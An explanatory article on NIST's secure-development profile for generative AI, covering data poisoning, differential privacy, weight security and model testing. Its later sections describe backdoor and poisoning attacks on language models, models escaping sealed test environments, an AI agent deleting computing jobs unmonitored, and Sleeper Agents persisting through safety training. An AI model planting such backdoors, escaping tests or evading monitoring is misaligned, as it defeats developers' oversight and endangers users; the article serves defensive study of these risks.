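# Secure development practices for generative AI and dual-use foundation models

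## The 2023 assignment and the software framework NIST adapted

Secure software development means building programs with few weaknesses an attacker could use, and in a way that lets the maker find and repair any that remain. The US government's general guide is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In July 2024, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extended the framework to generative AI, which means models that produce text, images, audio or other content resembling the data they learned from. The document is NIST Special Publication 800-218A (the Profile).

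### The assignment

The project began with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice of 2 November 2023 that invited companies, universities and other groups to join a consortium alongside the agency's new AI Safety Institute. The notice listed nine tasks for members. The third was to "develop approaches to incorporate secure-development practices for generative AI", with special attention to dual-use foundation models. This task included guidance on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of models, guidance on privacy-preserving machine learning (ways of training on personal data without exposing it), and guidance to ensure that developers have environments in which to test. Item 4 also covers testing environments, and item 5 also covers privacy-preserving machine learning, along with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system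 to find its flaws.

Much of this wording follows Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed three days earlier. Item 3 combines assignments that were separate in Section 4.1 of the order. One was to produce a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. Another concerned red-teaming and called for guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models", a clause quoted in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). NIST answered the two assignments with different documents, so the Profile, which is the companion to the SSDF, covers only part of item 3. The institute took up the safety clause in its misuse guidance, which it revised in a second draft (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025).

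The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that refuses dangerous requests still counts, because the definition disregards safeguards that the developer adds for users.

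The Profile's credits do not mention the consortium. Four of the six authors worked at NIST, one at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and one at a consultancy, Scarfone Cybersecurity. They thank the people who sent comments and those who attended a workshop. At least one consortium member, the policy company OpenPolicy, took part by submitting a public comment.

### The framework for ordinary software

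NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* is based on existing practice documents from industry groups such as BSA, OWASP and SAFECode. Version 1.1, from 2022, has 19 practices, which describe outcomes, and 42 tasks, which are actions that may help achieve them. The framework leaves the choice of tools to the developer. The practices fall into four groups, illustrated below with the example of a company that makes an appointment-booking program for medical clinics.

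"Prepare the Organization" (PO) covers what a company does before it writes any code. The company writes down its security requirements, such as a rule that only a clinic's own staff may see that clinic's patient records. It decides who is responsible for those requirements, trains its programmers, and sets up separate machines for building and testing the program.

Under "Protect the Software" (PS), the company stores its source code so that only people who need to change it can. With each release it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Altering the file changes the hash, so a clinic can check that its copy is genuine. The company also archives every release in case it later has to work out which versions contained a flaw.

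"Produce Well-Secured Software" (PW) covers the design and the code. The designers work out how an attacker might reach the patient records, and a qualified colleague who wasn't involved in the design reviews it. The programmers check the calendar library from an outside supplier, review and test their own code, and ship the program with secure settings on by default.

Then a clinic reports that a patient can open someone else's appointment by changing one digit in the web address. "Respond to Vulnerabilities" (RV) covers the company's response. The company confirms the report, corrects the faulty line and issues a new release. It also searches the rest of the program for the same mistake and changes its review procedure to make a repeat less likely.

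### Where AI models strain it

That repair depended on someone finding the faulty line of code. A trained model has ordinary code around it, but most of its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Nobody can read those the way a programmer reads source code.

Booth and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a blurred boundary between code and data. In the booking program, code decides what happens and the appointments are only the data it processes. In a model, the training data shape what the program does, so an attacker who can alter the data may change the program's behaviour without changing its source code. Developers may also take training data from sources they neither know nor trust. The boundary also blurs when people use the model, because a user's question and an attacker's instruction both arrive as plain language through the same channel.

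The usual methods for tracking versions and reproducing a build suit the code that defines a model's architecture, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Booth and colleagues concede that developers cannot fully track the data collection and processing that went into those weights. They also warn that some models are so complex that nobody can easily inspect them thoroughly, which might allow arbitrary code to run undetected.

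They recommend that developers apply the practices in full where they fit, go as far as they can elsewhere, and document the parts that the practices do not cover. The documentation is probably the most useful of these to an outsider, since a buyer can act on a written list of gaps much more easily than on a general assurance.

### How NIST made the Profile, and how to read it

NIST held a virtual workshop on 17 January 2024 and based its draft on what it heard there (NIST, 2024). It released the draft on 29 April, along with three others that answered the same executive order. Those three covered generative AI risk, international standards and synthetic content, and drew on a written request for information. Comments closed on 2 June, and NIST published the final version on 26 July, about six months after the workshop.

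The result is one long table that reprints the SSDF's practices and tasks, tags the ones NIST changed or added, and gives each task a priority. "High" means critically important compared with other tasks, "medium" means the task directly supports the security of model development, and "low" means beneficial but generally no more important than most others. Of the 48 tasks, 21 are high priority, 22 medium and 5 low. Because nearly half are high priority, the ratings are of limited help to a small developer deciding where to start.

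The next column holds the AI-specific advice, in entries labelled with a letter and a number. An R is a recommendation, which the organisation should follow. A C is a consideration, which it should think about following, and an N is a note that only adds information. Task PO.1.2, on documenting the security requirements for software, has one of each. PO.1.2.R1 is to make the requirements cover model development, model operations and data science. PO.1.2.C1 is to consider reusing the organisation's existing scheme for classifying data. PO.1.2.N1 lists data, model and system cards, which are short documents describing a dataset, a model or a whole system, as possible forms of documentation. Ten tasks have no AI-specific advice, including most of those on tracing the root causes of a flaw. The last column points to related guidance.

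All of this advice concerns what to do. Booth and colleagues wrote that NIST was considering another column, of implementation examples, for the "how".

Some of the changes to the old text are small but telling. The practice of protecting "all forms of code" became one of protecting code and data, and model training joined the list of environments that a developer must secure. The outright additions are one practice, PW.3, and six tasks:

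| Addition | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PW.3 (practice) | Check that the data for every stage of a model's development are sound before anyone uses them | set by task |
| PW.3.1 | Analyse that data for poisoning (harmful examples that someone has planted), bias, homogeneity and tampering | High |
| PW.3.2 | Track the data's provenance, meaning its origin and history, when known, and document which data lack it | Medium |
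| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples, inputs that someone designed to mislead a model, in training and testing data | Medium |
| PS.1.2 | Protect the data from unauthorised access and modification | High |
| PS.1.3 | Protect model weights and configuration parameters in the same way | High |
| PO.5.3 | Monitor how software behaves in development environments, continuously | High |

Five of the six tasks concern data or weights, which have no real counterpart in the booking program. The sixth, PO.5.3, would make sense for any software company.

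### What the public comments changed

NIST (2024) listed more than two dozen submissions on the draft, from Google, OpenAI, IBM and Lockheed Martin, and from security start-ups, campaign groups and private individuals. The final version thanks commenters only as a group, so a change that matches a request is not proof that the request caused it. The draft and final versions can still be compared, because OpenPolicy (2024) copied most of the draft's table into its comment.

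The clearest matches are with BSA (2024), the software industry's trade association, which asked NIST to revise the recommendations on tracking and verifying where data came from. In the draft, developers were to track the provenance of "all" the data used for a model. The final text includes the words "when known" and a new note that verification is sometimes impossible. These changes partly weaken the recommendation, but the final version also adds that developers should record which data have no known provenance. For a model trained on data from all over the web, a record of what is unknown is more achievable than a complete history.

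BSA also objected to the advice on reverting to earlier models. The draft told developers to be prepared to roll back, since that might be the most feasible response in some cases. The final recommendation is more demanding, telling developers to set criteria and processes in advance both for rolling back and for ceasing to use a model.

OpenPolicy had less success. It wanted NIST to replace the draft's periodic audits of models with continuous ones, but the final text keeps them periodic. It also wanted "automated agents" on the list of threats that developers should consider when they assess risk. NIST added other threats to that list, such as the misconfiguration of data pipelines, but left agents out.

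M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse, proposed in its *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group* that NIST organise the document around an AI-specific life cycle. NIST kept the general software life cycle for consistency with SSDF 1.1, but encouraged readers in a footnote to adapt it to whatever machine-learning life cycle they use. The final text partly meets the request by adding a recommendation for controls that extend "beyond the traditional SDLC" (software development life cycle). M3AAWG also asked for guidance on AI coding tools. The Profile treats human-written and AI-generated code alike, on the assumption that developers check all code before they use it.

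IBM asked for a clear division of roles among the organisations that develop a model, those that build software on it and those that acquire the product (Livesay, 2024, *IBM to NIST*). The final table has no column for these roles. Booth and colleagues instead suggest that the parties agree on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its part.

### Limits, and the loss of the order

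The Profile's main limitation, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge, is that it addresses only cybersecurity risk, as the SSDF does. They refer readers to other NIST publications for data privacy, intellectual property and bias. The Profile therefore omits most of what item 3 asked for on safety, trustworthiness and privacy-preserving machine learning. Although its title names dual-use foundation models, which the order defined by the harm they could help people do, the Profile mainly covers protecting these models from attackers. No task in its table covers testing whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

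The scope runs from sourcing data to building the finished model into other software. It excludes deployment, operation and most data governance. However, one high-priority recommendation, under RV.1.1, is to log, monitor and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs, which seems to apply mainly to deployed models.

The Profile is "not a checklist to follow", so organisations are to weigh risk, cost, feasibility and applicability, and adapt or omit items accordingly. Use is voluntary outside the federal government. This flexibility suits developers of different sizes, but readers learn little from a company's claim to follow the Profile unless the company lists which tasks it performs.

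President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). That June, the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remains part of NIST. The Profile remained in place after both changes. NIST had issued it under a 2014 statute on federal information security, so its authority did not depend on the order, although its description of its audience still relies on the order's definitions. In January 2025, NIST's framework page still described the Profile as supporting the order (NIST, 2025). By April 2026, NIST had removed that statement from the page's overview but kept the Profile. Companies and researchers continued to use it as a reference. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed submissions to NIST on the security of AI agents (systems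 in which a model takes actions by itself) and found SP 800-218A among the frameworks they cited.

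## Keeping training data sound and private

Suppose the company behind the booking program trains a language model to answer patients' questions. It downloads millions of public web pages, buys a collection of medical articles, and gets permission to use clinics' letters to patients. Anyone on the internet could have tampered with the web pages, and the letters contain private details that the model might repeat. Booth and colleagues discuss tampering at some length but leave most of the privacy problem to other guidance.

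### From collection to training

Under task PS.1.2, the company protects the data from the day they arrive. It limits who can read or change the files and continuously monitors them for alterations. It also watches for leaks of the clinics' letters, a check that would be pointless for public web pages. Booth and colleagues suggest keeping the data after training where feasible, because developers who can go back to them have a better chance of finding the root cause of a flaw.

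Before training, under practice PW.3, the company checks that the data are intact, usually with cryptographic hashes, which it already publishes with its software releases. It hashes each file on arrival, stores the hashes separately, and compares them with new ones just before using the data. Such checks can stop real attacks. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how earlier researchers bought expired domains on such lists, which let them choose what later downloaders would receive. If the compilers of a list had recorded a hash of each page, a mismatch would reveal the swap immediately, although harmless edits would also cause mismatches.

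A matching hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed. If someone adds a false claim to an encyclopedia article an hour before a company downloads it, the company hashes the poisoned version, and the hashes match in every later check.

Provenance records (PW.3.2) partly help with this. For the medical articles, the company can record the supplier, the date and every processing step. For a web page, it can record the address and the date, but it usually doesn't know who wrote the comments on the page. The record may look complete even though it omits the author, whose identity matters most if a comment was written to poison the training data.

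So the company also has to check the contents of the training data. For PW.3.1, Booth and colleagues list methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and also suggest that a person examine the data. They don't say which method works against which attack, or how well.

Finally, PW.3.3 calls for adversarial samples. The developer trains the model on misleading inputs paired with the responses it should give, and tests whether such inputs mislead it. Booth and colleagues want controls on the samples themselves, which is sensible because attack text that leaks into the ordinary training data would poison it. Adversarial samples work against attacks that the developer can imagine. They are much less effective against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because the trigger can be almost any string.

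### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether poisoning should be measured as a percentage of the training data, as researchers used to do. That measure made large models seem safer, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is far more text than most attackers could plant. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data at random. The team trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and extra runs with half and double the data.

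Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. The team tested this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. An increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

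The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other settings. In one, a backdoor switched an existing model from English to German. In the other, fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

This means the filters a developer uses under PW.3.1 need to be very accurate. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter that catches 97% of them leaves 300, which would still be enough for the attack to work. Human reviewers can't easily make up for a filter's errors. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's dataset would contain about 155 million of them. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% would send reviewers about 1.5 million clean documents along with the 250 harmful ones.

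The result does not show that 250 documents can take over any model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Would the attack work in practice?

In a 2026 study, Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. They simulated an attacker posting comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, text extraction kept 72% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one open data pipeline. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated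 commenting can manage that many. The estimate comes from a single pipeline and ignores any defences the websites have against bots.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data poisoned with text that favoured one brand over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers) with clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept far more of the effect.

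Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend, with larger models more susceptible. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to act as agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data after the first stage of training. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. With 0.1% poisoned data and a trigger that occurs in ordinary text, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. Ordinary capability tests showed no difference between poisoned and clean models.

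One possible reason larger models shed one kind of poison and keep another is that instruction tuning constantly exercises a model's general opinions, while clean data never contain the trigger and so never correct the response to it. The stage of training may also matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training. Nobody has settled the question for models the size of today's leading ones.

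The agent attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack, roughly 500,000 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with a rarer trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The near-constant figure of 250 documents therefore probably doesn't apply to complicated behaviour, although even a weak backdoor could matter in an agent that many people use.

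### Defences against poisoned data

One family of filters looks for statistical outliers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes "spectral signature" methods, in which a developer examines a model's internal representation of each training example and removes examples that stand out in an unusual direction. These methods seem most promising for catching strange text. Hu and colleagues got their best results with poison written as ordinary technical prose, which leaves such a filter very little to detect.

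Having a model paraphrase web text before training may help with some attacks. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived. They also propose using provenance by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, treating comments separately from the main text, and flagging comments that appear between one crawl and the next. These methods would make use of the records from PW.3.2, though Graf and colleagues haven't tested how much poison they would remove.

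Other defences are designed for cases where some poisoned data gets through. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) presents a training method, a kind of "defensive poisoning", that aims to neutralise backdoors even when developers don't know the attacker's trigger or intended behaviour. The method is close in spirit to PW.3.3. Hu and colleagues have more confidence in checking an agent's actions before they run, because the agent has to issue the harmful command eventually, whatever the trigger was. Developers can also search the finished model for backdoors.

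### What a model can give away

The clinics' letters present a different problem, because the data may be genuine. Language models sometimes memorise training text and can reproduce passages of it word for word or nearly so. In task PS.3.2, Booth and colleagues recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people already allowed to see those data. Such a restriction is a reasonable precaution, but it rules out a public chatbot. A developer who wants to release the model needs some way to limit what it can reveal.

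The main one is differential privacy, which Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, call a gold standard for formal statements about anonymisation. Take a randomised training procedure M and two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

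Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If there is a 1% chance that training without one patient's letter produces a model that reveals her diagnosis, then with ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, and including her letter can raise that chance to about 7.4% at most. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, no letter could affect the model, so it could learn nothing from the letters.

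Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how the model learns:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, compute the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that example.
3. Clip any gradient that is too long. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length (or norm) is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. No single example can now pull harder than the limit.
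4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the weights with the result.
6. Add the privacy loss from this update to a running account, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

Noise is needed as well as clipping, because without it an attacker might still work out one example's exact contribution. The noise reduces accuracy, but for a given setting its size doesn't depend on the number of examples in the batch, so it has less effect in large batches.

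### Judging a privacy guarantee

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) fulfills another assignment from the 2023 executive order. It comes closer than the Profile to the guidance on privacy-preserving machine learning in NIST's consortium notice, although it covers data analysis in general. NIST illustrates the approach as a pyramid with the privacy parameter ε at the top and exposure during data collection at the base, and a good ε offers little protection if the layers beneath it are weak.

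Near and Darais (2023) explain in the draft of these guidelines that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if they have different values of δ, or if one protects a person and the other protects a single record. A breach that leaks the raw data nullifies the guarantee. (Following the suggestion to keep training data for later investigation carries this risk, so the access controls in PS.1.2 become part of the privacy protection.) Near and Darais also warn that private algorithms are easy to get wrong and recommend existing software libraries. Noise can also magnify bias, because it affects results for small groups more.

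The guidelines do not set a threshold for adequate privacy. Co-author Gary Howarth said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". A buyer who hears that a model is "differentially private" therefore has to ask for ε, δ and the unit of protection, and then judge whether the protection is adequate.

### VaultGemma as a worked example

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Other developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves everything the model memorised earlier unprotected. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 updates on batches of about 518,000 text sequences each. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

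To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50, exactly or with small differences. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model without private training.

Differential privacy lowered VaultGemma's performance substantially. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The first three rows are benchmark scores from Sinha and colleagues. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and show average FactScore, a measure of how much of a model's answer is factually correct.

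| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training sets a model back by roughly five years of progress. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. But private training would be expected to cause the large drop in factual recall, because the training procedure cannot easily distinguish a rare fact that appears in only a few documents from a private detail.

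The guarantee also applies to individual sequences, rather than to whole documents or people. The developers cut long documents into several sequences, and they sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately. Under the general rule for groups, ε grows in proportion to the number of records, so for seven copies of a one-sequence letter it rises from 2 to 14, and the factor rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. The guarantee would be even weaker for a patient whose details recur across many letters.

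### Federated learning and encrypted computation

Federated learning is another technique that often comes up alongside differential privacy. NIST (2025) has published a series of articles on it and opened a testbed for privacy-enhancing technologies. In federated learning, the clinics keep their letters. Each clinic trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes to the weights to a coordinator, which combines them. This avoids a central store of letters that someone could steal, but the updates or the finished model can still reveal what the letters contained. It also makes PW.3.1 harder to carry out, because the coordinator can't inspect the data for poison.

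Encrypted computation lets a company process data that it can't read. It protects the data from whoever runs the computers, but the resulting model is the same as ordinary training would have produced, including the passages it has memorised. It can be combined with differential privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals.

### Why private training does not stop poisoning

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so it protects against a single poisoned record, but its guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. Souly and colleagues used 250. With ε = 2 for each record, the group rule gives ε = 500 for all of them together, which allows the probability of a backdoor to grow by a factor of e^500, or about 10²¹⁷. Because no probability can exceed 1, this bound gives no guarantee. The allowance δ also grows with the size of the group. For VaultGemma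 the bound would be even looser, since the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and most would fill more than one sequence.

To guarantee ε = 2 for the whole group, a developer would need an ε of 0.008 for each record, which would take far more noise than VaultGemma's training used. Clipping and noise might still weaken a poisoning attack in practice, but the developer would have to show that by experiment, because the privacy guarantee doesn't imply it.

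## Protecting, testing and repairing models

Once the medical chatbot has finished training, the company has to protect its weights. Someone who copies them can run the chatbot without the company's filters and usage limits, and someone who alters them can change what it tells patients.

### Guarding weights and training environments

Booth and colleagues treat weights much like code. Under PS.1.1, the company stores the weights on the principle of least privilege, so each person or program gets only the access its work requires. Staff should use the weights indirectly. For example, a researcher can send questions to a service that runs the model, without opening the file. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights. They also recommend storing reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separately from the model and the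 data. An intruder who altered the scores could steer the training without touching the weights.

PS.1.3 strengthens protections in proportion to the risk, PO.5.1 separates the environments for developing and testing models, and PO.5.3 monitors activity in them. Booth and colleagues say little about how these measures burden researchers, so the last column below is an inference from how each measure works.

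| Measure | Main threat | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (PS.1.1, PS.1.3) | A stolen password that opens everything | Waiting for permissions |
| Indirect access (PS.1.1) | An employee, or malware on a laptop, copying the weights | Harder to study the model's internal workings |
| Encryption (PS.1.3) | Theft of disks or backups | Managing keys; no help once a running model has decrypted its weights |
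| Approval by several people (PS.1.3) | One dishonest or coerced insider | Delay until a colleague is free |
| Separate environments (PO.5.1) | An intruder moving from a test machine to the weights | Duplicate tools and slower transfers |
| Continuous monitoring (PO.5.3) | Attacks that get past everything else | False alarms and less privacy at work |

Companies can also cap outgoing traffic, which protects weights particularly well because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in about 13 minutes. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, copying it would take more than nine days, which gives the company a chance to detect the theft through monitoring. Booth and colleagues don't mention such caps, but leading developers now use them.

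### How much protection is enough

To protect a model "in proportion to the risk", a developer must decide how strong an attacker to plan for. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues offered a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels and a rough set of protections for each. A developer at level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

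Later work has focused on that top level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls, chosen to keep level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They cover buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead and can't add in an emergency. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind models and finds 44 ways to attack it. This know-how is harder to guard than model weights because some of it can leak in a short conversation.

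Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described how far it is from that level. In May 2025, it reported limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Its risk report of August 2026 lists ten controls on weights, including hardware security keys, a list of programs that may run, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that these protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new attack methods, and Anthropic believes no leading developer can yet stop them. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of the risk report and did not identify which six.

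Even the stated scope may be hard to meet. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which concerns an older version of the company's policy, argues that the policy's "corporate espionage teams" must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Companies that supply a developer's computers are unusually well placed to reach its weights.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of the resources needed to protect models. From April 2026, the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features, which few smaller developers could do.

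Protecting a model's weights does not prevent unauthorized use of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took the weights, which were protected because access was indirect, but the contractors could use the model without them.

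Monitoring has gaps too. Anthropic checked all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2% of others, and the blogger reports that the cyber incidents behind a higher risk rating in August all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. In another case, an AI agent outside the monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. The company thinks the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

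### Protecting test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation. This is strong evidence that test environments need protection too. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had reached real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open.

The 2023 consortium notice requested guidance on testing environments, but the advice under PO.5.1 is mostly about keeping intruders out and limiting what each user can reach. Separating environments is only a "consideration", although PO.5.1 has high priority. PO.5.3 is also useful here because continuous monitoring of software can detect a model's attempt to escape.

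Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. Testers should also tell the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment, so that they find the holes first. They should check that each test can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs.

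### Testing the model

PW.7 covers human-readable code, and PW.8 covers code as it runs. For PW.7, Booth and colleagues recommend scanning every model for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. Some model files can contain ordinary program code that runs when someone opens them, and a scanner can look for malware there. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because it is only a pattern in billions of numbers.

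Under PW.8, the company tests the chatbot in operation. Integration tests check that the chatbot works with the appointment system. A red team tries to make it reveal a patient's letter, and adversarial tests feed it inputs built to mislead it. Booth and colleagues recommend automating tests where possible and repeating them whenever the company retrains the model or adds a data source. Retraining can change any of the weights, so earlier test results are weak evidence about the new version.

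Suppose the company picks 1,000 questions from patients at random and the chatbot answers all of them safely. If the chatbot's true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. At a million questions a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The company would need about 3 million safe answers without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

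The limit applies only to questions like the ones in the sample, but attackers choose their own questions and can keep trying. If a manipulative prompt works on average once in 1,000 attempts, then even if the company tested that exact prompt 1,000 times, it would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who sent it 3,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Red teams help because they choose their inputs as attackers do, but it is hard to interpret the result when a red team fails to break a model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends comparing the team's skill, time and resources with those of a real attacker, and making its task easier to compensate for any shortfall. One way to do this is to give the team more access to the model than an attacker would have.

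### Finding backdoors in a finished model

Random testing is almost useless for finding a backdoor. If the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of it appearing at any given position in random text is 1 in 125 trillion. Ordinary capability tests don't help much either, as Hu and colleagues found with their poisoned agents.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor that testing has missed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Training on adversarial examples taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

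Looking inside the model seems more promising. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of backdoored models. The classifiers detected almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and those from real attacks might look different inside the model. The classifiers also work only when the trigger is present, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it before release. A developer who follows PW.7 can therefore report that a scan found no backdoor, but can't conclude from it that the model has none.

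### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. Vassilev, a co-author of the Profile, published the paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

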